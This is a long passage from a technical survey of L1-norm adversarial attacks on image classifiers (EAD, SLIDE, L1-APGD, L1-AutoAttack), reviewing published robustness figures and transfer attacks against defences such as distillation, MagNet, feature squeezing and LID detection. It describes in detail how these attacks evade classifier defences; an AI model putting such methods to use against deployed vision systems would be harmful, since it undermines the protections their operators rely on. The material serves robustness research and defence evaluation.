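EAD lowers L1 distortion relative to the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack by 37% on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet. The reduction grows with the number of pixel values, probably because a larger image gives the L2 attack more places to spread its change. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation covers the equivalent of 40% of the image's 268,203 values, compared with about 0.25% for EAD.

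In return, the other two distortions rise. On ImageNet, the L2 size more than doubles, and the largest single change goes from about 8 intensity steps to 75. Chen and colleagues report that people still can't see the difference in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. The two attacks produce clearly different perturbations, and comparing them at the same κ does not hold distortion equal in any norm.

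The paper also compares EAD with an L1 version of I-FGM. Here EAD's reduction in L1 distortion is even larger, at 87% on ImageNet even under the elastic-net rule. But the L1 version of I-FGM is a weak baseline, because it only divides the gradient by its L1 norm. It therefore steps in the same direction as the L2 version and changes nearly every pixel. On MNIST its average L1 distortion was 32.9, slightly more than the L2 version's 30.3. So the L1 attacks in use before EAD did little to limit L1 distortion.

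### SLIDE: many pixels per step

EAD is slow, and it has no setting for the maximum perturbation size, ε. To measure robust accuracy at a given ε, a tester has to run the full search and discard any perturbations larger than ε. Adversarial training needs a much faster attack because it computes new adversarial examples for every batch of images.

When an L1 limit is the only constraint, the steepest PGD step changes just one value, so a run of 20 steps can change at most 20. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced SLIDE (sparse L1 descent), an attack that can change many values in each step. It selects every value whose gradient is above a chosen percentile in absolute size, and moves them all by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of each gradient. On a CIFAR-10 image, the 99th percentile selects 31 of the 3,072 values.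 If the whole step has an L1 size of 1, each of them moves by 1/31, or about 8 levels on the 0–255 intensity scale.

SLIDE also skips any pixel value already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range. Otherwise, the attack would waste part of each step on values that can't move any further in that direction.

If the perturbation then exceeds the budget ε, SLIDE projects it back to the nearest perturbation with an L1 size of ε. This projection uses the same shrink-or-reset step as EAD, but EAD's threshold is fixed, so the total can vary, while SLIDE calculates the threshold that brings the total to ε. For example, if the changes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the budget is 0.7, the threshold is 0.1. Subtracting it from each change gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.7.

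Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. With a suitable percentile, it raised the loss far more than PGD with the one-value step. It also beat an earlier L1 attack based on the Frank–Wolfe method, whose steps shrink steadily from the start. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that this schedule gives too much weight to the first few steps and causes the attack to get stuck early.

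SLIDE was about as effective as EAD. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE for 100 steps with 20 random restarts and a budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. A model trained on L1 attacks had a robust accuracy of 66.6% under either attack. A model trained on L-infinity attacks had a robust accuracy of 19.4% under SLIDE and 17.6% under EAD. On an ordinary MNIST model with a budget of 10, SLIDE was stronger, reducing accuracy to 13.0%, compared with 18.8% for EAD.

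### L1-APGD: using the whole budget

Croce and Hein found two weaknesses in SLIDE. One is that it projects onto the L1 budget first and then clips pixels to between 0 and 1. The result is always a valid image, but clipping can leave part of the budget unused.

For example, suppose two pixels start at 0.9 and 0.5, the L1 budget is 0.4, and a gradient step would raise them by 0.5 and 0.4. The L1 projection subtracts 0.25 from each change, leaving 0.25 and 0.15. But the first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before reaching the maximum value of 1, so clipping cuts its change to 0.1. The changes now total 0.25, which leaves more than a third of the budget unused.

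The exact projection takes the room into account from the start. It sets the size of each change to

max( 0, min( [proposed change] − λ, [room at that pixel] ) )

and chooses λ so that the sizes add up to the budget. If they already fit within the budget without any subtraction, λ is 0. In the example λ is 0.1. The first pixel uses its full room of 0.1, the second changes by 0.3, and together they use the whole 0.4.

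Croce and Hein proved that the exact projection takes the same order of computing time as the plain L1 projection, since both mainly involve sorting the values. In simulations on random images, the exact projection used the full L1 budget, while clipping after the plain projection left much of it unused, especially when a step changed fewer than 50 values. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, and it improved slightly when Croce and Hein gave it the exact projection. Shirian and colleagues later used the same projection for their capped attacks, finding λ by repeatedly halving an interval.

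SLIDE's other weakness is that it changes a fixed percentage of the values at each step. Croce and Hein found that 1% worked best on average, but the best percentage varied from model to model. Their attack, L1-APGD, takes the same kind of step but adjusts the number of values as it runs. It starts by changing a fifth of them, or 614 on CIFAR-10. Every 4% of the run, it counts how many values in the best image so far differ from the original, and sets the number for the next steps to two thirds of that count. The attack therefore searches widely at first and later refines a small set of pixels.

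The step size depends on the same count and starts at the full budget ε. If the number of values per step has fallen by less than 5% since the last checkpoint, the steps may be too long to make further progress, so the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, the step size returns to ε and the search restarts from the best image so far. Users don't have to set these values by hand, which removes a common source of error in testing defences.

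Croce and Hein also shrink the budget as the attack runs. The most damaging perturbations in an L1 budget tend to leave most values unchanged, so they lie on edges and corners of the allowed set, which are hard to reach in a few steps. With a larger budget, the same points lie inside the set instead of on its boundary. L1-APGD therefore spends the first 30% of its iterations at a budget of 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε. For the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, the three budgets are 36, 24 and 12. Each time the budget drops, the attack projects its best image onto the smaller set and continues from there.

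In their tests, 25 steps of L1-APGD without the shrinking radius beat 100 steps of SLIDE on the two CIFAR-10 models whose results they plotted. They then compared several attacks on twelve models, with a budget of 12 and 100 iterations. L1-APGD now used the shrinking radius, and EAD was given nine times as many iterations. On a model trained against L2 attacks, robust accuracy was 48.9% under EAD, 48.8% under SLIDE and 37.1% under L1-APGD. On one trained against L-infinity attacks, the figures were 14.5%, 14.2% and 8.0%. L1-APGD was the strongest white-box attack on eleven of the twelve models.

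### When gradients mislead

The exception was a network by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes in the input can switch activations on and off abruptly, so the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. The network classifies 79.4% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy seemed to stay above 72% under three of the white-box attacks, but it fell to 41.4% under L1-APGD and to 20.2% under an attack that uses no gradients.

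Tramèr and Boneh had seen something similar on MNIST and traced it to the first layer of the network. A model trained on L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3 had learned filters that ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so these filters are switched off and their gradient is exactly zero. An L1 attack can switch a filter on by pushing a pixel past 0.3, but the attack can't tell from the gradient that this would help. With an L1 budget of 10, the model's robust accuracy was 66.9% under SLIDE and 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack, which needs only the model's predicted labels.

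Researchers call this gradient masking. Because of it, high robust accuracy under EAD, SLIDE or L1-APGD may mean that the attack failed, and a tester can't tell from the accuracy alone.

### L1-AutoAttack and the overstated defences

For this reason Croce and Hein put four different attacks together in L1-AutoAttack, and counted an image as robust only if all four failed on it:

- L1-APGD with the ordinary training loss, in five runs of 100 iterations.
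- L1-APGD with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, which steers towards particular wrong labels, again in five runs.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change and tries nine wrong labels in turn.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It proposes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss, for up to 5,000 queries.

Square Attack already existed for L2 and L-infinity budgets. To adapt it to L1, Croce and Hein had to change how it stays within the limits, because clipping its squares to the pixel range worked poorly. Their version makes each proposed square three times too large and then projects it exactly onto the limits, which produces a sparser change.

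In 2021 Croce and Hein ran L1-AutoAttack on published CIFAR-10 models at ε = 12, using 1,000 test images for each. Five of the models came with an L1 robustness figure from their developers. Kim, Tack and Hwang trained one of these five against L-infinity attacks, as Xu and Yang did with another. Madaan, Shin and Hwang trained a third against several norms at once. Maini, Wong and Kolter also used several norms for the other two, AVG and MSD, which differ in how their training combines the attacks. The table also shows the results of running EAD and SLIDE for many iterations.

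| Model | Developers' figure | EAD | SLIDE | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Tack and Hwang | 81.18% | 24.4% | 19.9% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.63% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| Madaan, Shin and Hwang | 55.0% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| Maini, Wong and Kolter, AVG | 54.0% | 50.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| Maini, Wong and Kolter, MSD | 53.0% | 50.1% | 51.7% | 46.5% |

The first two rows are the most striking. A model that supposedly resisted L1 attacks on four out of five images resisted them on fewer than one in six. Croce and Hein could not get the model's original weights and retrained it from its developers' code, so the comparison isn't exact, but differences between training runs are unlikely to explain a 66-percentage-point gap.

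Most of that gap came from weak testing with the attacks already available. A thorough run of either EAD (2017) or SLIDE (2019) would have lowered the 81% to about 24% or 20%, and would also have greatly lowered the figure for Xu and Yang's model. In the other three rows, the new attacks lowered the figures by a further 2 to 4 percentage points compared with the better of EAD and SLIDE.

L1-AutoAttack, like every attack, gives only an upper limit on these models' robust accuracy. Croce and Hein also took the best result of five older attacks on each image, which together used more than twice as much computation as L1-AutoAttack. This gave a slightly lower robust accuracy than L1-AutoAttack on four of the twelve models. The largest difference was 0.7 points, on Xu and Yang's model. The next largest was 0.6 points, on a model that Croce and Hein had trained on L1-APGD examples and that may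 have adapted to that attack in particular.

### From one budget to the whole curve

L1-AutoAttack measures how many images a model still classifies correctly under attack at one chosen ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a single budget is not enough to compare models, because one model can be more robust than another at ε = 12 and less robust at ε = 20. Their figures are for L2 budgets, under which 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied.

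Some attacks, such as EAD, look for the smallest successful change to each image. Such an attack yields one L1 distance per image. The share of images whose distance exceeds a budget ε is the robust accuracy at ε, so a single run gives an estimate for every budget.

L1-APGD was among the strongest attacks available but needs a fixed budget, so Scionis and colleagues adapted it. Their version, APGD-min, gives each image its own radius. The radius shrinks towards the smallest change found so far after a successful step and grows after a failed one. APGD-min keeps the sparse steps, exact projection and checkpoints of L1-APGD.

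Scionis and colleagues then used an algorithm to divide a fixed number of queries among four L1 attacks, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. At each stage, the algorithm added the queries that most reduced the gap, per query, between the ensemble's result and the best result of the entire pool. They ran it on 17 models and tested the resulting ensemble on 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 12,000 queries per image, the algorithm gave 9,000 to APGD-min, 2,700 to PDPGD, 300 to FMN and none to ALMA. The pool did not include EAD.

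Scionis and colleagues compared whole curves of robust accuracy against budget, and this ensemble did at least as well as L1-AutoAttack on all 13 new models. The margin was small, with the ensemble averaging 98.9% and L1-AutoAttack 97.8% on a scale where 100% means matching the pool's best result at every budget. The comparison also somewhat favours the ensemble. L1-AutoAttack doesn't produce a whole curve, so they ran it at about ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve is below the line, the line overstates robust accuracy and makes L1-AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

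At the usual budgets of 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet, the ensemble matched or beat L1-AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models. Robust accuracy was 0.6 points lower on average under the ensemble, but the ensemble used more computation. L1-AutoAttack used between 219 and 3,682 queries per image on these models because it stops processing an image once an attack succeeds. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble beat L1-AutoAttack on only 2 of the 13 models at these budgets.

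Across the 30 models in the study, the 12,000-query ensemble never gave a robust accuracy more than 2.5 points below L1-AutoAttack's. Robust accuracies measured with L1-AutoAttack since 2021 are therefore probably close to what the best current attacks would give, but earlier figures can be far too high.

The new ensembles draw only on gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that they don't accurately measure the robustness of defences that hide gradients. On the network by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, robust accuracy was 27.2% after ten runs of L1-APGD and 16.9% after the full L1-AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

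## Transfer from an undefended model to a defended one

The claim that L1 examples transfer better rests on five experiments from 2017 and 2018. Each experiment compared EAD with the Carlini–Wagner attack at the same confidence margin κ, using examples computed on an undefended network and tested on a defended one. Pin-Yu Chen, the EAD paper's first author, took part in all five, so they are not independent of one another.

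### Defensive distillation

The EAD paper's own transfer test used defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). This method trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns from the ordinary labels, but its softmax divides every logit by a temperature T. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 normally become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, but at T = 100 they become about 34%, 33% and 33%. The second network then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, also at temperature T. Once trained, it runs at the normal temperature of 1.

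This procedure gives the second network very large logits. To output 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 100, it needs logits that are 100 apart, such as 200, 100 and 0. At a temperature of 1, those logits give the top label a probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes almost zero. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ and cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

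Distilled networks still have adversarial examples, however. The Carlini–Wagner attack and EAD avoid the rounding by taking their gradients from the logits. Chen and colleagues ran both attacks directly on distilled MNIST networks, with random wrong labels as targets, and both succeeded on at least 99.9% of images at every temperature from 1 to 100. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations were only about a fifth larger in L2 at T = 100 than at T = 1.

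A transfer attack also avoids the problem, because it needs no gradient from the target model. Chen and colleagues borrowed this test from Carlini and Wagner, who had shown that raising κ lets L2 examples transfer to a distilled network. They computed targeted examples for 1,000 MNIST images on an undefended network and submitted them to a network distilled at T = 100. They chose MNIST because attacks on it needed the most distortion per pixel of their three datasets. The table shows the results for randomly chosen wrong labels, where EAD used β = 0.001 and the elastic-net rule. The sizes are averages over the successful examples.

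| κ | Carlini–Wagner success | L1 | L2 | EAD success | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 10.2 | 1.03 | 0.6% | 4.9 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 22.0 | 2.00 | 8.4% | 16.5 | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 38.3 | 3.32 | 37.0% | 28.4 | 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 49.6 | 4.15 | 76.3% | 40.2 | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 61.3 | 4.98 | 95.2% | 52.3 | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 70.9 | 5.64 | 98.6% | 66.2 | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 82.1 | 6.40 | 90.0% | 75.6 | 6.42 |

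### What the margin does

At κ = 0, almost no examples transfer, because the source model scores the wrong label only slightly above the others. Larger margins improve transfer but require more distortion. At κ = 50, EAD's average L1 distortion was 66, which is enough to turn 66 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white.

Past a certain point, raising κ lowers the success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search on the source model may then fail to find any image that reaches the margin. The success rate at large κ therefore depends on both how often the attack reaches its margin on the source model and how often the resulting images transfer, and the published figures don't separate the two.

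The highest success rate was 98.6% for EAD and 87.4% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gap is much wider in the worst case, which counts only the hardest of the nine wrong labels for each image. The two attacks were about level there up to κ = 30, where EAD reached 23.7% and the Carlini–Wagner attack 23.0%. EAD then rose to 87.0% at κ = 50, while the Carlini–Wagner attack peaked at 30.5% at κ = 35 and fell to 0.5% by κ = 50.

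This pattern suggests that much of the worst-case gap comes from the Carlini–Wagner search failing at large margins. Chen and colleagues also used different optimisers for the two attacks, Adam for Carlini–Wagner and a shrink-or-reset procedure for EAD. Running EAD with β = 0 would have separated the optimiser's effect on the gap from the L1 penalty's, but the published transfer results don't include that setting.

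### Comparing perturbations of equal size

The Carlini–Wagner attack had a higher average success rate than EAD at the same margin κ for every tested value from 15 to 30. At κ = 20, the rates were 44.4% for Carlini–Wagner and 37.0% for EAD, but the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were also larger in both L2 (3.32 against 2.99) and L1 (38.3 against 28.4).

At similar L2 sizes, EAD succeeded more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack. At κ = 25, EAD succeeded on 58.0% of images with an L2 size of 3.45. Interpolating between its results at κ = 20 and κ = 25 gives a success rate of about 52% at an L2 size of 3.32, roughly 8 percentage points above the Carlini–Wagner attack's 44.4% at that size. At κ = 50, the sizes were nearly equal, and EAD led by 18 points, with 98.6% at 5.76 against 80.6% at 5.64. That gap somewhat overstates EAD's advantage, because the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate had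 already passed its peak. At its peak, the Carlini–Wagner attack reached 87.4% with an L2 size of 4.98, about 8 points below EAD's 95.2% at 4.81.

These sizes are averages over successful examples only, so the two attacks' averages cover different images. At κ = 0, for example, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations had an average L2 size of 1.97 across all the images on the source model, but the 1.1% that transferred averaged only 1.03. The images that need the least change seem to transfer most easily. If the same holds at κ = 50, EAD's average includes harder images on which the Carlini–Wagner attack failed, so comparing the averages understates EAD's advantage at equal distortion.

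Chen and colleagues also tried the L1, L2 and L-infinity versions of I-FGM, and none transferred more than 1.7% of the time. This is weak evidence about the norms, because I-FGM has no margin setting and they used the smallest budget that fooled the source model for each image. EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack did no better when their margin setting, κ, was 0.

### A model trained against L-infinity attacks

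Mądry and colleagues trained a much harder target, an MNIST network, on PGD examples that changed each pixel by up to 0.3, and they invited others to attack it within the same limit. Transfer attacks within that limit achieve little. In the group's own tests, the network still classified between 95.4% and 97.0% of images correctly when attacked with examples from a separately trained copy and from a network of a different design.

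In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) removed the limit. They trained ordinary networks with the same architecture as the defended model and generated adversarial examples from either one or three of them. They reasoned that an example that fools three networks is more likely to fool a fourth. They attacked 1,000 random test images, with β = 0.01 for EAD. For PGD, they tried budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 per pixel and reported the one with the highest success rate. They also ran PGD without its random starting point, a version they call I-FGM.

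The targeted results were:

| Attack | Success, three sources | L1 | L2 | Success, one source | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 34.2 | 2.48 | 0.1% | 17.4 | 1.11 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 69.4% | 68.1 | 4.86 | 4.8% | 47.9 | 3.24 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.04 | 51.5% | 81.7 | 5.46 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 70 | 34.8% | 169.7 | 10.88 | 75.8% | 114.6 | 7.50 |
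| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 | 3.21 | 3.6% | 13.2 | 2.22 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 5.18 | 32.7% | 33.8 | 3.74 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.71 | 67.2% | 59.1 | 5.40 |
| EAD, κ = 70 | 67.2% | 148.9 | 10.36 | 82.7% | 91.2 | 7.23 |
| PGD, best budget | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.95 | 41.2% | 214.5 | 10.18 |
| I-FGM, best budget | 75.1% | 144.5 | 7.41 | 39.2% | 133.6 | 6.80 |

EAD had a higher success rate than the Carlini–Wagner attack at every margin, and larger changes to the images do not fully explain the difference. With one source and κ = 50, the two attacks had almost the same L2 size, but EAD succeeded on 67.2% of images and Carlini–Wagner on 51.5%. With three sources and κ = 50, EAD had the higher success rate and the smaller size in both L1 and L2. These average sizes also cover only successful examples.

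Using three source networks helped both attacks up to κ = 50 but hurt them at κ = 70, probably because a perturbation has to reach the margin on all three at once, which becomes too hard when the margin is large.

In targeted attacks at κ = 30 with three sources, EAD succeeded more often than either form of PGD, with about a third of the L1 distortion or less. In untargeted attacks with three sources, PGD fooled the defended model on 99.9% of images, about the same as EAD's 99.6% at κ = 50. With one source, PGD reached 99.7%, while EAD's best was 94.7%.

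PGD changed the images far more to achieve this. With three sources, its average L1 distortion was 270.5, against 57.7 for EAD at κ = 50, and its budget allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.8. A budget that large can turn any image into uniform grey, so a high untargeted success rate is not impressive. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's examples look much closer to the originals and that the largest single change is therefore a poor measure of visible distortion. They support this with sample images, in which PGD's noise is obvious even at a budget of 0.3, but they did not ask viewers to rate the images.

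### How much the L1 penalty contributed

Sharma and Chen also varied β, which shows the effect of the L1 penalty more directly. With three sources and κ = 10, targeted success rose from 1.4% at β = 0.0001 to 4.8% at 0.001 and 27.4% at 0.01. Over the same range, the average L1 distortion fell from 31.7 to 25.8 while the L2 distortion rose from 2.4 to 3.2, so the total change became smaller but more concentrated.

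At κ = 50, changing β made almost no difference with three source models. The success rates were 98.7%, 98.6% and 98.5%, all higher than the Carlini–Wagner attack's 92.9%. Even a very weak L1 penalty gave the full lead, so most of that lead may come from the optimiser. With one source model at the same κ, however, success rose from 36.8% to 49.8% and then 67.2% as β increased, and only the last is higher than the Carlini–Wagner attack's 51.5%.

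The L1 penalty therefore helped most where the attack was otherwise weak, at low margins or with a single source. Sharma and Chen similarly conclude that the penalty matters most for an attacker who wants to keep the distortion low. The largest β they tried was 0.01, so a stronger penalty might have helped more.

### The limit the model was trained for

These results are consistent with what Mądry and colleagues reported about their model. They trained it to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but EAD's largest change averaged 0.88 at κ = 10 and almost 1.0, enough to turn a black pixel white, at κ = 30. The Carlini–Wagner examples also exceeded the limit, with average largest changes of 0.55 and 0.87 at the same values of κ. Mądry and colleagues had already found that the model's accuracy dropped sharply when changes slightly larger than 0.3 were allowed.

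This model also suits sparse attacks particularly well. Tramèr and Boneh later found that its kind of training produces filters that ignore pixel values below about 0.3. These filters remove much of a change that is spread thinly over many pixels but let a few large changes through.

Training with a larger budget does not solve the problem. Sharma and Chen retrained the model with budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. At 0.3 it classified 98.2% of unaltered images correctly, but at 0.4 its accuracy fell to 11.35%, the score a model would get by answering "1" for every image in the MNIST test set.

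Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) independently found the same weakness without using EAD. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, they attacked Mądry and colleagues' model in several norms and found that fooling it took no larger L2 or L0 changes than fooling an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues had reported good resistance to L2 attacks, even at a budget of 4.5, but they had measured it with PGD, which relies on the model's gradients. Schott and colleagues also used attacks that need only the predicted label. One of them, the Pointwise Attack, adds random black and white pixels until the model misclassifies the image, then restores as many pixels as it can while keeping the image misclassified.

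So the model was weak in general against changes outside its L-infinity limit, not only against L1 changes. EAD exploited this weakness better than the Carlini–Wagner attack did.

### MagNet

The other defences in this group of experiments leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect or repair adversarial images before they reach it. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) does this with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary images tends to reconstruct those well and unusual images badly.

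MagNet's detector is meant to catch large changes. It rejects an image that differs too much from an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Some versions also compare the classifier's probabilities for the image and the reconstruction, and reject the image if they are far apart. An image that passes goes through the "reformer", which also uses an autoencoder and is meant to remove small changes. The classifier then labels the reformer's output instead of the original image.

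In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) computed untargeted examples on an unprotected classifier and submitted them to the same classifier protected by MagNet. They call this a black-box attack because the attacker knows nothing about MagNet, though the attacker does have the classifier's exact weights. The test therefore measures how well the examples get past MagNet more than how well they transfer between models.

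On MNIST, the best Carlini–Wagner setting succeeded on 10% of 1,000 images, and the best EAD setting succeeded on 90%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 52% and 80%. The 80-percentage-point gap on MNIST is the largest between the two attacks' best results in any of the five experiments.

A larger κ does not always make an attack more effective against MagNet. The reformer can repair examples with a small margin, and the detector catches those with a large margin because they are further from normal images. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues found that MagNet was vulnerable between κ = 10 and κ = 20, where the reformer was starting to fail and the detector was not yet effective. EAD's best results came at κ = 15 on both datasets.

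They then tried to strengthen MagNet by adding two detectors that compare probabilities and by increasing the number of filters in each autoencoder layer from 3 to 256. The table gives EAD's success rates on MNIST with the elastic-net rule and the best κ.

| Version of MagNet | EAD, β = 0.001 | EAD, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 46.2% | 90.2% |
| With two more detectors | 7.5% | 55.6% |
| With larger autoencoders | 31.2% | 94.3% |
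| With both | 1.9% | 65.1% |

The extra detectors kept the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate below 4% at every margin, but EAD with β = 0.1 succeeded on more than half of the images. EAD did far worse with β = 0.001, the value used in the distillation experiment. It needed a strong L1 penalty here, unlike in the attack on Mądry's model with three sources and κ = 50. On CIFAR-10, the larger autoencoders improved the defence against the Carlini–Wagner attack but raised EAD's best success rate from 80% to 94%.

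MagNet's autoencoders normally learn by minimising the squared reconstruction error, an L2 measure. To test whether this caused the weakness to L1 changes, Lu and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the absolute error. EAD still evaded the defence on both datasets.

The success rates may overstate how weak the original MagNet was. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce the strength that Meng and Chen reported, even with the published training settings and some help from Meng, so they attacked versions they had trained themselves. They ran both attacks on the same versions, so the comparison between the attacks is less affected.

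The distortion figures are a bigger problem for that comparison. For MNIST, the paper reports an average L1 size smaller than the L2 size for several EAD examples, which is mathematically impossible. The CIFAR-10 figures don't have this fault, but the EAD examples behind the winning 80% result had an average L2 size of 0.81, about six times the 0.13 of the best Carlini–Wagner examples. Their L1 size, which measures total change, was slightly smaller, at 2.9 against 3.7.

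Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed MagNet in 2017 with a version of their L2 attack that accounted for its autoencoders. Testing a defence with attacks designed specifically for it later became normal. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used such attacks to break thirteen published defences, although most of the developers had tried to test them this way. The 2018 results are therefore more useful now for comparing EAD with the Carlini–Wagner attack than for judging the defences.

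### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, a defence by Xu, Evans and Qi, simplifies an image and rejects it if the classifier's probabilities for the original and simplified versions differ by more than a threshold. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) explains that the defence uses two kinds of simplification because reducing the number of intensity levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels.

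Smoothing ought to work well against sparse perturbations, which makes this an interesting test for EAD. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, ran it on 100 images from each dataset. They set the threshold so that the system rejected at most 5% of ordinary images. For MNIST, the system reduced each pixel to black or white and smoothed the image over 2 × 2 blocks. For CIFAR-10, it kept 32 levels per colour and added a second kind of smoothing. The untargeted results were:

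| Dataset and margin | Carlini–Wagner success | L2 | EAD success | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, κ = 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST, κ = 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 80% | 2.77 |
| MNIST, κ = 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 95% | 3.26 |
| MNIST, κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 97% | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 46% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 78% | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 94% | 1.55 |
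| CIFAR-10, κ = 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 100% | 2.67 |

On MNIST, EAD still succeeds more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack at equal L2 size. At an L2 size of 2.77, EAD had a success rate of 80%, while interpolating between the Carlini–Wagner results at κ = 20 and κ = 30 gives about 41%. Reducing pixels to black or white removes any change that doesn't cross the halfway point, and EAD's largest changes at κ = 20 averaged 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

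On CIFAR-10 the two attacks did about equally well from κ = 30 upwards. At κ = 50 the Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly ahead, by two to four images out of 100, in the untargeted test and both targeted ones, although Sharma and Chen write that EAD did better "in all cases". EAD's remaining advantage was its L1 distortion, which was about 30% lower at κ = 50.

The L-infinity attack, I-FGM, also fooled the system on all 100 CIFAR-10 images when untargeted, with an average L1 size of 81 and an L2 size of 1.83. EAD needed an L1 size of 83 and an L2 size of 2.67 to do the same, so the sparse attack's perturbations were no smaller by either measure. On MNIST, I-FGM also reached 100%, but it changed pixels by up to 0.9 and visibly damaged the images.

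### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues had proposed in 2018 that adversarial images can be recognised by how their neighbours are arranged inside the network. The measure they used, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), compares an image's internal representation with those of other images:

LID(x) = −1 / [ average of log(rᵢ / rₖ) over the k nearest neighbours ]

Here rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour. If most of the neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. Ma and colleagues computed this estimate at each layer of a network and trained a detector on the results.

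Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested the detector on 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. They trained a separate detector for each attack and margin, which gives the defender an unrealistic advantage. When they attacked the same CIFAR-10 network without regard to the detector, the detector caught 89% of Carlini–Wagner examples at a margin of κ = 0, but only 43% of EAD examples chosen by the elastic-net rule. The difference disappeared at higher margins, and by κ = 40 the detector caught about 40% of each. Training one detector on examples with several margins did not help, and its detection rate stayed below 46%.

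They also computed untargeted examples on different networks with similar accuracy and submitted them to the network with the detector. For comparison, they recorded how many of these images the target network classified correctly with no detector at all. This is a plain transfer test between separately trained networks, with lower figures meaning a more successful attack:

| κ | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD |
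|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 94.7% | 96.3% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| 20 | 58.0% | 28.7% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| 30 | 23.4% | 8.2% | 88.2% | 77.5% |
| 40 | 5.2% | 1.8% | 84.5% | 69.3% |

EAD transferred better than the Carlini–Wagner attack at every margin on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 at κ = 40, EAD fooled the target on about 31% of images and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 16%, though both rates are low compared with those on MNIST.

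EAD did better than Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 because more of its examples fooled the target network, even though the detector caught more of them at every margin (23% against 18% at κ = 40). The reported rates imply that about 19% of the EAD examples both escaped the detector and fooled the network, against about 10% of the Carlini–Wagner examples.

Lu and colleagues matched the attacks by κ and did not report the perturbation sizes in this test. They set β to 0.1, ten times the highest value used in the attack on Mądry's model, where raising β at a fixed margin had increased the L2 size. EAD therefore probably made larger L2 changes to these images than the Carlini–Wagner attack did, which may explain some of its lead.

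## Transfer between different network designs and on larger images

EAD outperformed the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and most of the source models had the same design as their targets. Someone attacking a deployed system usually faces larger images and a network of unknown design.

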